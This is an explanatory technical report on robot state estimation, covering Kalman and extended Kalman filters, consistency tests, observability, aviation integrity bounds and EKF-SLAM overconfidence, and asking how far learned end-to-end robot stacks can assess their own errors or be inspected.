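# State-estimation guarantees in classical and learned robot software, and what they mean for introspection

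## How robots estimate the world, and two meanings of introspection

In robotics, state estimation means working out from imperfect sensor readings where a robot is, how it is moving and what is around it. Delivery robots, drones and driverless cars all need this information before they can act, but no sensor supplies it directly and without error. Wheels slip, satellite positions vary by metres, and cameras record only brightness values. Since about 1960, engineers have used algorithms that compute both an estimate and its likely error. More recently, neural networks have taken over a growing share of this work, and in some robots they handle every step from camera image to motor command. This change matters for introspection, which can mean either a robot's ability to detect its own mistakes or an engineer's ability to find out what the robot's software represents about the world.

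### A robot in a corridor

This example uses an imaginary small wheeled robot in a straight corridor 20 metres long. Counters on its wheels measure roughly how far it has rolled, and a laser rangefinder on its front measures the distance to the end wall. The numbers are also invented, but the arithmetic below is what a real estimator uses.

The *state* is the set of quantities that matter for acting, here the robot's position along the corridor and its speed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) defines it more strictly, as a minimal set of variables that, together with future control inputs, determines the system's future regardless of its past. Position alone is not enough, because a robot parked at the 6-metre mark and one passing it at full speed have different futures. What the state must include also depends on the task. Position, orientation and velocity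 may be enough for a car in city traffic, while software for a racing car must also account for tyres and suspension.

A *state estimate* is a computed value for the state together with a statement of its uncertainty, such as "5.0 metres from the start, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres". When the state holds several quantities, the uncertainty is given as a matrix called the *covariance*. Its diagonal entries give the expected squared error of each quantity, and its other entries show how the errors in different quantities are correlated. If the corridor robot is rolling faster than estimated, it has probably also travelled further than estimated, so the errors in speed and position tend to have the same sign. A rangefinder reading that puts the robot ahead of its estimated position therefore also justifies raising the estimated speed, even though the rangefinder doesn't measure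 speed.

These estimators repeat two steps, predict and update. Suppose the estimate is 5.0 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the wheels then report one metre of travel. The predict step moves the estimate to 6.0 metres and, because wheels slip, widens the standard deviation, say to 20 centimetres. At 6.0 metres the rangefinder should read 14.0, but it reads 13.7. The 30-centimetre gap is the *innovation*, which Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes as the part of the latest measurement that the prediction leaves unexplained. The update step shifts the position by a fraction of the innovation, and that fraction is smaller when the rangefinder is less precise relative to the prediction. If the rangefinder's own standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the fraction is four fifths. The new estimate is 6.24 metres,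 and its standard deviation falls to about 9 centimetres, slightly better than the rangefinder's alone.

The best-known algorithm with this cycle is the Kalman filter, which uses the fraction that minimizes the expected squared error. When the motion and measurements follow linear equations and the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve), the current estimate and its covariance contain all the useful information from earlier measurements, as Lee points out, so the robot can discard the old readings.

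So far, the robot has had a floor plan that gives the length of the corridor. Without one, it has to estimate both the wall's position and its own, a task called *simultaneous localization and mapping*, or SLAM. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons for wanting a map. Other tasks, such as path planning, often need one, and a map also limits the error in the robot's estimate of its own position. If a robot only adds up its movements, that estimate drifts further and further from the truth. Recognising a place it has already mapped, which roboticists call a loop closure, can cancel much of the accumulated drift.

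### From sensor to motor

A *classical pipeline* has separate modules for estimation, mapping, planning and control, each with models that engineers wrote. The easiest way to understand it is to follow one laser scan through it.

The scan consists of several hundred distances measured at different angles. Some beams have hit the end wall, others the side walls, an open door or somebody's legs. The *front end* picks out the beams that hit the end wall and passes on one matched measurement, a distance of 13.7 metres to that wall. Cadena and colleagues explain that this module is needed because estimation requires a formula connecting each measurement to the state, and nobody can write a workable formula for every pixel of an image or every beam of a laser. Features such as walls and corners are far easier to model. Deciding which feature a measurement belongs to is called *data association*.

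The *back end* computes the estimate from the matched measurements. It may be a filter that runs the predict-and-update cycle, or it may search for the trajectory and map that are most probable given all the measurements. Cadena and colleagues describe the search as the standard formulation for SLAM. The back end usually also sends information back to the front end, for instance to help confirm a loop closure. It passes the position, 6.24 metres, and its covariance to the rest of the robot.

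Suppose a person walks towards the robot. A tracking module estimates her position and speed, and a prediction module forecasts her position over the next few seconds. The planner uses the robot's state, the map and the forecast to produce a trajectory, which is a list of timed positions and speeds. The trajectory might have the robot slow down, keep left and stop half a metre short of the wall. The controller compares this trajectory with the latest state estimate many times a second and outputs motor commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the same sequence in cars. Perception outputs bounding boxes around detected objects, prediction outputs their likely trajectories, planning produces a trajectory for the car itself, and control turns that into steering, throttle and braking.

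The controller in such a pipeline commonly treats the estimate as the true state. Lee sets out the separation principle, which proves that this is the best policy when motion is linear, noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic, with no further constraints. Outside that class of problems, the proof can fail to apply, for example when one action would yield more informative measurements than another.

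The modules run concurrently, at different rates. Gammelli and colleagues give typical rates for a small drone: object detection runs at about 30 cycles a second, three-dimensional mapping at 2, the trajectory planner at 10 and the flight controller at 200, while motion sensors deliver up to 1,000 readings a second. Each module uses the latest available output from the others. Much of this data passes through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which programs publish messages of a defined type on named channels. ROS includes tools for recording, replaying and displaying these messages, so an engineer can log a classical robot's estimated position like any other message.

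### Learned stacks, by degree

A *learned stack* is robot software in which trained networks do the perception and planning. It is *end-to-end* if one network maps sensor data to plans or actions, though the term is also used more loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes the term as overloaded and points out that the driving systems it covers keep plenty of structure, but are end-to-end because their training couples the parts around the final driving behaviour. Learned systems can usefully be sorted by how much an engineer can read between the sensor and the motor.

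The smallest departure from the classical pipeline is a learned module that outputs an explicit state. In the corridor, a network would take a camera image and output "end wall, 13.7 metres", and the other modules would run as before. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a racing controller. Its perception module estimates the centre line, boundaries and curvature of the track ahead from an onboard camera. These estimates go to a model predictive controller, an optimiser that plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first command and then plans again. Another network tunes the optimiser's objective. It learned in simulation to imitate a slower controller with a longer horizon and perfect knowledge of the track. On tracks it had not trained on, the system came close to the slower controller's lap times with over 90% less computation per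 step.

This system describes the track explicitly but does not estimate the error in that description. Trisovic and colleagues regard camera perception errors as hard to model or bound, so they designed the controller to work without an error estimate. They also assume that the car's own state is known.

End-to-end networks with readable intermediate outputs come further along the spectrum. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such network, the model behind the company's driverless taxis. Training signals run back through the whole network, and its parts pass information to each other as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that no engineer assigned a meaning to. The network also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, and a separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectories it generates. Waymo presents the design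 as an improvement on both modular and "pure end-to-end" systems, but it counts as end-to-end under the definition above. Waymo's research model EMMA, built on Google's Gemini, is a clearer example. It turns raw camera data directly into planned trajectories, detected objects and road elements, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

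A corridor robot of this type would output a wheel speed together with an estimate such as "end wall, 13.7 metres". A classical controller receives only the reported distance, whereas the end-to-end network's wheel speed may depend on the embeddings as well as that distance, or on the embeddings alone.

Policies at the far end go from images to actions with nothing readable in between. In driving, *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites an architecture that maps a camera image, a few measurements and a high-level command straight to an action, and contrasts it with networks that also learn to detect objects or estimate depth. In household robotics, the leading type is the *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a large network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. π0.5, a VLA published in April 2025, is still a common starting point.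 It joins a pretrained vision-language model to a smaller network that generates short sequences of continuous motor actions. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that both top entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household-task competition, built on π0.5.

Real systems can mix approaches. The same team's 2026 entry still uses π0.5 for most tasks, but for 14 others it uses an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

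With an image-to-action policy, the corridor robot takes in a picture of the far wall and outputs a wheel speed. It may stop half a metre short of the wall every time, although no variable in its software is named "distance". Gammelli and colleagues maintain that a robot must still perceive, estimate and plan to some degree, however its designers organise the software. One would have to take measurements of a particular network to find out whether it contains anything like a position estimate.

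### Three kinds of assurance

Suppose a building manager wants to be sure the corridor robot's position error stays under half a metre. An engineer could offer a proof, a statistical bound or a good track record, which are quite different kinds of assurance.

A *proof under assumptions* covers every run that meets the assumptions. Lee derives a simple proof that in a linear system without noise, the estimation error shrinks to zero even from a wrong starting guess, provided the measurements reveal enough about the motion and the rule for corrections is suitable. If the robot assumes it starts at 2 metres when it really starts at 5, the range readings will bring the estimate to the right value. But if it assumes the corridor is 20 metres long when it is 22, the estimate will settle two metres from the truth. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the wrong corridor length violates one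 of its assumptions.

A *statistical bound over a distribution* does not require examining the inside of the software, so it is available for a trained network too. If the robot makes 300 runs, drawn at random and independently from the runs it will face in service, and the error stays under half a metre in all of them, the manager can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred service runs will exceed that limit. This assumes that the service runs keep coming from the same distribution, so the bound does not cover another building, where the end wall may be made of glass.

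A *record of good performance* is a count of what has happened so far. Waymo has the most impressive one in robotics. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, and *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) puts the total at 200 million by August 2026. The company claims a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers in the places where it operates. This is strong evidence, even though Waymo compiled it. But Waymo keeps retraining and redeploying its software, so a series of different systems drove those miles, and next year's streets may differ from last year's. An analyst therefore has to add assumptions about how past and future driving are related to get a statistical bound from the record. The word *guarantee* is best kept for proofs and statistical bounds, which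 state their conditions.

### Two senses of introspection

*Self-assessment* means that the system predicts its own errors or uncertainty. The classical corridor robot does this when it reports its position with a standard deviation of 9 centimetres. It can also use the innovation. If somebody steps in front of the rangefinder, the reading may be 5.0 metres where the estimator predicted 14.0. That 9-metre gap is about forty times the typical gap of about 22 centimetres, so a simple threshold can raise an alarm. A learned robot needs another device, such as an extra network output trained to predict the error, or a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that watches the running system.

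Self-assessment was an unsolved problem for classical robot software too. In 2016, Cadena and colleagues called for SLAM systems that detect imminent failure and recover from it, and judged that no existing approach could do this. Later research on "introspective perception" pursued the same aim for learned components.

*Inspection of internals* means examining a system's internal data to find what it represents about the world. For the classical robot, an engineer opens the log and finds the position, 6.24 metres. For a robot that runs an image-to-action policy, the log holds images, motor commands and perhaps millions of unnamed activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. The engineer might train a *probe*, a small model that estimates the distance to the wall from those activations, but would then have to establish how reliable its estimates are.

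A robot can have either kind of introspection without the other. An image-to-action policy with a good monitor may halt whenever it is about to fail, though nobody can read the robot's position from the policy. The classical robot with the wrong floor plan displays its position to the centimetre, but that position is two metres off, and the robot raises no alarm because its range readings agree with its predictions. The rest of this report is about how far a robot can detect its own errors, and how far an engineer can read what it represents, once a trained network has replaced an explicit state estimate whose properties could be proved and checked.

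## What the Kalman filter guarantees and how it checks itself

The Kalman filter has the strongest guarantees in classical state estimation. Rudolf Kálmán published it in 1960, and within the decade the Apollo spacecraft's navigation computer was running it. Under a short list of assumptions, its estimate is provably the most accurate available and its covariance is provably correct. Engineers can also test both against data, and one of the tests works while the robot is running.

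### The model and the two steps

The filter needs a linear model of how the state changes and of what the sensors read in each state. Chen, Heckman and colleagues (2018), in *Weak in the NEES?*, write it in the usual form, where k counts time steps:

- motion: xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ + wₖ
- measurement: zₖ = H xₖ + vₖ

Here x is the state, u the command and z the measurement. The matrix F advances the state by one step. If the state is position and speed and a step lasts one second, F adds the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. B gives the effect of the command, and H maps the state to what the sensor measures. The last terms are random. Process noise w, such as wheel slip, has covariance Q, and measurement noise v has covariance R.

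The predict step starts from the last estimate x̂ and its covariance P. A bar marks the predicted values, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

- predicted state: x̄ = F x̂ + B u
- predicted covariance: P̄ = F P Fᵀ + Q

The update step then brings in the new measurement.

- innovation: ν = z − H x̄
- innovation covariance: S = H P̄ Hᵀ + R
- gain: K = P̄ Hᵀ S⁻¹
- new estimate: x̂ = x̄ + K ν
- new covariance: P = P̄ − K S Kᵀ

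Suppose the corridor robot now has worn wheels and a cheap rangefinder. After the predict step, its position has a variance of 4 square metres (a standard deviation of 2 metres). The rangefinder's variance is 1 square metre. Subtracting each range from the corridor's 20-metre length gives a position reading, so H is 1. The innovation variance S is 4 + 1 = 5, the gain is 4/5 = 0.8, and the new variance is 4 − 0.8² × 5 = 0.8. If the reading puts the robot 2 metres ahead of its predicted position, the estimate moves forward by 1.6 metres.

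The measurement z enters only the equations for the innovation and the new estimate. The covariances and the gain depend only on F, H, Q, R and the starting covariance, so an engineer could compute them all before the robot runs. The robot will report a variance of 0.8 after this update whether the innovation was 2 centimetres or 200 metres. Its reported uncertainty therefore doesn't measure how well the model fits the corridor the robot is in.

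### The theorem and its assumptions

Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, state the optimality theorem for a system without commands, with noise that is Gaussian and averages zero. It assumes that:

- F and H are known exactly and do not depend on the state
- the process noise is independent from one step to the next and keeps the same distribution, and so does the measurement noise
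- the filter uses the true noise covariances Q and R
- the starting estimate and covariance are the true mean and covariance of the initial state.

Textbooks add that the process noise, the measurement noise and the initial error must be independent of each other. Known commands don't change the estimation error, because they shift the true state and the prediction equally.

If all of this holds, the Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error of any estimator that uses the same measurements, including neural networks of any size. If the noise is not Gaussian, the filter is still the best among estimators that form weighted sums of the measurements, but a nonlinear estimator may be more accurate.

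Under the same assumptions, the estimation error averages zero over all the runs that the model could generate, and its covariance is exactly P. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) defines a consistent estimator as one that has these two properties when no outliers are present. For safety, it is usually enough that the errors average zero and are no larger than P indicates. Chen and colleagues call this weaker property covariance consistency, and it is what "consistency" means in the rest of this report.

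The filter's assumptions are surprisingly hard to satisfy. Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated radar that tracks moving targets and measures their distance, direction and radial speed. Their targets turn, so the motion is not linear, but three other violations remain even when the targets fly straight at constant speed. The targets move mostly horizontally, which the filter's starting covariance does not reflect. The radar's noise is independent and identically distributed in distance and angle, but not after conversion to x, y and z coordinates. The formula for radial speed depends on the target's position, so H depends on the state. Even when they fix everything except this last violation, by simulating a physically impossible radar, the true noise covariances are not the best settings for the filter. Noise values trained directly for accuracy give smaller errors.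 In the original problem, a filter with such values also beat the neural network that the team had built to replace it. The section on heuristics covers how engineers choose these values in practice.

### Observability and recovery from a wrong start

A filter cannot estimate parts of the state that the measurements carry no information about. A system is *observable* if a series of measurements, together with the known motion model and commands, determines the state completely. A linear system whose state has n entries is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking H, HF, HF², …, HFⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

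In the corridor, with position and speed as the state and a sensor that measures position, the stack has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its rank is 2. Two readings a second apart give two positions, and their difference gives the speed. If a speedometer replaces the rangefinder, both rows become (0, 1) and the rank drops to 1. The speedometer readings would be the same if the robot had started three metres further along. A filter will still output a position, but all the information in that position comes from the starting guess and the motion model, and its variance grows without limit.

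The stability result also needs a condition on the noise, *controllability*, which here means that the process noise can reach every part of the state, directly or through F. If the system is observable and controllable in this sense, and F, H, Q and R stay constant, the covariance settles at the same value wherever it starts, and the effect of a wrong starting estimate shrinks geometrically. Suppose wheel slip adds 3.2 to the position variance at every step, which brings 0.8 back up to 4. A robot that starts with a variance of 100 then reaches 0.99 after one reading, 0.81 after two and 0.80 after three. From then on, each reading removes 80% of the remaining starting error. In practice, this removes most of the worry about the fourth assumption in the list above.

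Controllability matters because the filter needs some process noise to keep its gain from shrinking to zero. Suppose a parked robot's filter has Q set to zero because the robot is expected to stay still. After 100 readings, the variance and the gain are both down to about 0.01. If a cleaner then pushes the robot two metres down the corridor, the next reading shifts the estimate by only about two centimetres. Engineers therefore often include more process noise than the physics suggests.

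Both conditions concern the filter's model. If that model is wrong, the covariance still converges, but possibly to a value unrelated to the real errors.

### Testing the filter against its own predictions

The running robot has to base its check on the innovation, because only there is the model's prediction compared with new data. The usual statistic is the *normalized innovation squared* (NIS), νᵀS⁻¹ν. With a single sensor reading, it is the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance. If the model is right, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables, with as many terms as the measurement has entries. With one entry, its mean is 1 and it stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases.

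In the corridor, S is 5. An innovation of 2 metres gives 4/5 = 0.8 and passes, while one of 6 metres gives 36/5 = 7.2 and fails. A single failure proves little, because even a perfect filter fails this test on average once in twenty readings, or every two seconds at ten readings a second.

Now suppose that the rangefinder is much noisier than its data sheet indicates, with a true variance of 9, while R in the filter is still 1. The gain remains 0.8. The new error is a fifth of the prediction error plus four fifths of the sensor error, so its variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 9 = 5.92, but the robot reports a variance of 0.8. The update has made the estimate worse, since the variance would have stayed at 4 if the robot had ignored the rangefinder. With R set to 9, the gain would have been about 0.31 and the variance 2.77.

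This fault shows up in the innovations. Their actual variance is 4 + 9 = 13, but the filter computes 5, so the NIS averages 2.6 instead of 1. These numbers are for the first update after the sensor goes bad. If the sensor stays bad, the larger errors carry over into the next prediction, and the error variance settles at 6.13 with an average NIS of 3.67.

Averaging makes the test much more sensitive. For a correct filter, the average NIS over 20 readings lies between 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of cases, so values of 2.6 or 3.67 are well outside the expected range. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) bases a "self-assessing" filter on such an average over a sliding window of recent readings. Averaging over time also assumes ergodicity, which here means that one long run has the same statistics as many separate ones.

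*Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains how to interpret the result divided by the number of measurement entries. A value below one means the filter is pessimistic, with covariances larger than necessary. A value above one means the covariances are too small for the errors or the estimates have a significant bias.

The average NIS can be near one even when the filter is wrong, because errors in two settings can cancel. Suppose the filter assumes a prediction variance of 4 and a rangefinder variance of 1, but the true values are 1 and 4. S is the sum of the two variances, so it is 5 either way, and the average NIS for that update is still exactly 1. Yet the gain of 0.8 is far too high, and the actual error variance is more than three times the reported one. Chen and colleagues therefore also require, for consistency, that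 the innovations be uncorrelated over time. When the gain is too high, the estimate moves too far toward each noisy reading and must be corrected at the next, so successive innovations tend to have opposite signs. In the long-run case with the bad rangefinder, their correlation is about −0.29 instead of zero.

Filters commonly use gating, which discards any reading whose NIS exceeds a threshold. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that the standard interpretation of the average NIS holds for the full set of innovations, but not for the subset that passes the gate. In the corridor example, with a gate at 3.84, a perfect filter's accepted readings average 0.76, which makes the filter look pessimistic. With the bad rangefinder, accepted readings at the first update average 1.05, which looks almost ideal. The rejection rate is a better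 clue, since the gate discards 22% of readings at that update, compared with 5% for a perfect filter.

The other standard statistic, the *normalized estimation error squared* (NEES), measures the estimation error itself. It is eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the true state minus the estimate. It also has a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom per state entry. NEES is the more direct test, but *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that it requires the true state, so engineers can compute it only in simulation or where an external system tracks the robot.

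Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A detailed simulator produces many independent runs, each with a known true trajectory and a set of noisy measurements. The engineer feeds the measurements to the filter and averages the NEES over all runs at each time step. With 50 runs and a state of position and speed, the average should lie between 1.48 and 2.59 in 95% of cases. A higher value means the filter is overconfident. The result is only as reliable as the simulator's own model of the system.

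### A fault that leaves the innovations clean

The robot with the wrong floor plan effectively had a constant two-metre bias in its only position sensor. The update equation shows why the innovation test cannot detect this fault.

If each reading is the true position plus a bias b plus noise, the filter pulls its estimate towards the readings until the estimate is also off by b. The reading and the prediction then both contain b, so it cancels out of the innovation. The innovations have exactly the mean, variance and correlation that a correct filter would produce, so the filter passes every test based on them.

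The bias shifts the average innovation only briefly. If the robot starts with a correct position, the first innovation is off by b on average, the second by a fifth of b, and the third by a twenty-fifth. For a two-metre bias, these shifts are 2 metres, 40 centimetres and 8 centimetres. The expected spread is about 2.2 metres, so even the first shift will usually go unnoticed. The shift fades just as quickly if the bias appears while the robot is driving. If the bias was already present when the robot first worked out its position from the rangefinder, the average innovation doesn't shift at all.

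A better algorithm would not help, even one that adds the bias to the state and estimates it, because the rangefinder measures only the sum of position and bias, and the wheels measure only changes in position. The observability matrix therefore has a rank one less than needed. A robot at 6 metres with no bias and a robot at 8 metres with a bias of minus 2 metres produce the same data however long they run.

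The NEES would reveal the fault, because a two-metre bias with a reported variance of 0.8 raises its average from 1 to 1 + 4/0.8 = 6. But computing it requires the true position, which has to come from a source outside the robot. A second sensor with independent errors can be used instead, such as a camera that recognises a door at a known position. Disagreement between the two sensors then shows up in the innovations, although the robot cannot determine from two sensors alone which one is wrong.

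### What a planner does with the covariance

Where the separation principle holds, the best command is the state estimate multiplied by a fixed matrix, the same one that would be used if the state were known exactly. For a given estimate, the covariance therefore has no effect on the command, which is the same whether the standard deviation is one centimetre or one metre. Greater uncertainty raises the expected cost, but the controller cannot reduce that increase.

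The principle no longer holds once the end wall is taken into account. It assumes a quadratic cost, which treats being 10 centimetres too far forward the same as being 10 centimetres too far back, but only one of these can end in a collision. With a hard limit like the wall, the best behaviour depends on the uncertainty, so planners commonly keep a safety margin of a few standard deviations around each obstacle.

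The reported variance of 0.8 gives a standard deviation of 0.89 metres and a three-sigma margin of about 2.7 metres. If the covariance is right and the errors are Gaussian, the position error exceeds this margin 0.27% of the time. With the bad rangefinder, the real standard deviation is 2.43 metres, and the error exceeds the margin about 27% of the time. This is a hundred times as often as intended, even though the margin was calculated correctly from the reported variance. In half of these cases, the robot is closer to the wall than its estimate indicates.

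Using a larger multiple of the standard deviation gives only limited protection. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations one time in ten million. In the corridor, that margin is 4.8 metres, but with the bad rangefinder the error still exceeds it about 5% of the time. To make claims about very rare errors, an engineer needs good evidence that the covariance is correct.

### Certified error bounds in aviation

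Satellite navigation for aircraft shows what such evidence involves. An aircraft approaching a runway in cloud may rely on GPS for both its track and its height, and an undetected error could put it into the ground. Europe's answer is EGNOS, a network of ground stations and geostationary satellites that corrects GPS signals and monitors them for faults. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) defines the terms:

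- The *alert limit* is the largest position error that the operation tolerates without a warning.
- The *protection level* is a bound on the position error that the receiver computes continuously, typically at a confidence level of 10⁻⁷.
- The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the warning.
- The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the crew gets no warning within the time to alert.

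For the most demanding approaches that EGNOS supports, down to a decision height of 200 feet, the alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically. The time to alert is 6 seconds, and the integrity risk may not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. EGNOS's committed accuracy is 3 metres horizontally and 4 metres vertically, 95% of the time. Most of the margin between the 4-metre vertical accuracy and the 35-metre vertical alert limit allows for rare errors.

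The receiver cannot measure its own error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is below the limit, the crew may use the service for that approach. If it is above, the service is unavailable, even though the position may be accurate. For illustration, with the Gaussian multiplier of 5.33, a vertical standard deviation of 2 metres would give a protection level of about 11 metres, well below the limit, while a standard deviation of 7 metres would give about 37 metres and rule the approach out.

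This is the same kind of safety margin as the corridor robot's, but its standard deviation is better supported. EGNOS ground stations at precisely surveyed positions measure the same satellite signals that the aircraft uses. They can therefore compare each signal with the truth, as the NEES does, and detect a drifting or biased satellite that would not show up in a single receiver's innovations. EGNOS uses these measurements to compute corrections and to bound the errors that remain in the satellite orbits, the satellite clocks and the delay in the upper atmosphere. The protection level is deliberately conservative, whereas an ordinary Kalman covariance aims to match the expected error.

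When conditions deteriorate, the bounds widen and the service becomes unavailable. On 11 and 21 October 2023, solar and geomagnetic activity disturbed the upper atmosphere, and parts of southern and northern Europe lost the approach service for limited periods. Maintaining integrity requires EGNOS to interrupt service in this way. The international standard allows a risk of 8 × 10⁻⁶ that the service drops out in any 15 seconds, whereas the European Union commits only to keeping that risk below 10⁻⁴ in the core of the service area and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in most of the rest. Aviation authorities may still publish approaches that use the service, provided they define extra measures where the interruptions make them necessary.

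The integrity figure comes from an analysis of what can go wrong and how quickly the monitors detect it. Nobody could establish it by counting flights, because that would take about 15 million approaches without a failure for 95% confidence. The analysis assumes a certified receiver with a clear view of the sky down to 5 degrees above the horizon. A delivery robot among tall buildings does not have that view. Signals reflected from the walls add a bias to its measured distances that a ground station elsewhere cannot observe.

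## Why nonlinear filters and SLAM can become overconfident

The corridor robot could only roll forwards and backwards, and its rangefinder reading changed by one metre for every metre it travelled. In an open hall, the robot also has a heading, which makes its equations nonlinear. Engineers commonly adapt the Kalman filter to handle this, but the proof that its covariance is correct no longer holds. In SLAM, the adapted filter becomes overconfident even when every landmark match and noise setting is correct, and researchers took years to find out why.

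### Tangents in place of fixed matrices

Fixed matrices F and H cannot express many relations in robot motion and sensing. A robot that drives a distance d with heading θ moves d cos θ along one axis and d sin θ along the other. Its range to a landmark is the square root of a sum of squares, and the bearing is an arctangent. Projecting a point onto a camera image requires dividing by depth, so an object twice as far away looks half as large.

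The *extended Kalman filter* (EKF) replaces each curve with its tangent at the current estimate. *Exploiting Symmetries to Design EKFs with Consistency Properties for Navigation and SLAM* (Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel, 2019) describes it as still prevalent in industry. The filter uses the exact formulas to move the estimate and predict each measurement. It computes the covariance and the gain using matrices of slopes, called Jacobians, in place of F and H.

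If the robot drives 100 metres with a heading error of 5 degrees, it ends up 8.7 metres to the side of where it should be and 0.4 metres short. The tangent reproduces the sideways error but omits the shortfall. The omission hardly matters at 5 degrees, but at 20 degrees the shortfall is 6 metres.

Linearizing breaks the optimality theorem's first assumption, because the slopes depend on the state. The filter may then not have the smallest mean squared error, P may not be the true covariance of the errors, and the filter is no longer guaranteed to recover from a wrong initial estimate. An engineer also can't compute P before the robot runs, because the filter calculates the slopes at its estimates, which depend on the measurements and their noise.

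One might expect these approximations to make the covariance too large about as often as too small. In SLAM, they make it too small.

### The parked vehicle

Suppose a stationary vehicle repeatedly measures the range and bearing of one beacon whose position it doesn't know. Each reading locates the beacon relative to the vehicle, but gives no information about the vehicle's own position or heading on the map, because moving or turning the vehicle and beacon together would leave every reading the same. A correct filter therefore never changes its estimate of the vehicle's position and heading or reports less uncertainty about them.

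*A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) proved that the EKF fails this requirement. Until then, most researchers had assumed that the method was sound if the filter kept the vehicle and all beacons in a single state vector with a full covariance matrix.

The fault arises in the correlation between heading and beacon position. When the beacon first enters the map, the filter computes how a heading error would displace it. The displacement is at right angles to the line of sight and, for a beacon 120 metres away, is about 2.1 metres per degree. The next reading is noisy, so the filter shifts the beacon's estimated position, which also shifts the line of sight. The stored displacement is no longer exactly at right angles to the line of sight, so in the filter's equations a heading error appears to change the range. If the line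 of sight has moved by one degree, a heading error of 5 degrees appears to change the range by 18 centimetres. A heading error has no real effect on the range, but the filter uses the range reading to correct the heading and reduces the heading variance accordingly.

In Julier and Uhlmann's equations, the gain for the vehicle's position is exactly zero. The gain for its heading is zero only if the filter places the beacon in the same direction as at the first sighting, and noise makes that practically impossible. Assuming a noisier sensor doesn't help, because if the heading estimate changes at one assumed noise level, it changes at every finite level.

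In the simulation, the heading started with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the sensor was accurate to half a metre and one degree. By the end of the run, the heading variance had fallen below 6% of its initial value, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 degrees. If the real error is still around 5 degrees, a vehicle driving to map coordinates 100 metres away will miss by about 8.7 metres, while its covariance indicates a miss of about 2.1 metres.

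Julier and Uhlmann also simulated a vehicle driving in a circle among five beacons. For the first 3,000 time steps, the errors stayed within their bounds and the filter seemed to work, but the map became inconsistent before step 5,000. They suspected that others had missed the problem because most published experiments covered only a few hundred steps, and the few long ones used a compass, which supplies the missing heading information.

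Another of their tests is less convincing. They moved the vehicle instantly by an exactly known displacement in map coordinates and counted the resulting drop in heading variance as spurious. But such a move reveals the heading, because the filter can compare the displacement with the change in the beacon's position relative to the vehicle.

According to *Affine EKF* (Song, Zhao and Huang, 2024), Bailey and colleagues ran further simulations in 2006 and confirmed that the filter eventually becomes inconsistent. They found that closer approximations of the curves did not prevent this, including the unscented filter, which sends a set of sample points through the exact formulas instead of using tangents. They also found that computing the slopes at the true state would solve the problem, but the true state is known only in simulation.

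Huang and Dissanayake (2007), in *Convergence and Consistency Analysis for Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM*, proved some basic cases. When the slopes are computed at the true state, a parked robot's uncertainty stays the same however often it observes a landmark, but when they are computed at the estimates, the heading variance can wrongly approach zero as observations accumulate. The size of the inconsistency depends heavily on the initial heading uncertainty. In their examples, it was plain with a standard deviation of about 10 degrees and negligible with one of 1.8 degrees.

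### Three unobservable directions, counted as two

Guoquan Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis gave the general explanation by applying observability to the filter's own linearized model. In *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties*, Barrau and Bonnabel (2016) develop their argument using a robot that moves in two dimensions.

With one landmark, the state has five entries: the robot's heading, its position (x, y) and the landmark's position (m, n). Sensors on the robot measure only relative quantities, so three small changes to the state leave every measurement as it was:

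- moving everything along the first axis: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0)
- moving everything along the second axis: (0, 0, 1, 0, 1)
- turning everything about the origin: (1, −y, x, −n, m)

A correct filter cannot gain information along these three directions. Adding landmarks enlarges the state, but the number of unobservable directions remains three.

The two shifts consist of fixed numbers, but the rotation depends on the positions of the robot and the landmark. The EKF evaluates its slopes at its latest estimates, which change at every update. It also uses two different estimates of the robot's position at the same moment, the predicted one when it processes the measurement and the corrected one when it makes the next prediction. A rotation that has no effect on the measurements at one set of estimates therefore appears to have an effect at the next.

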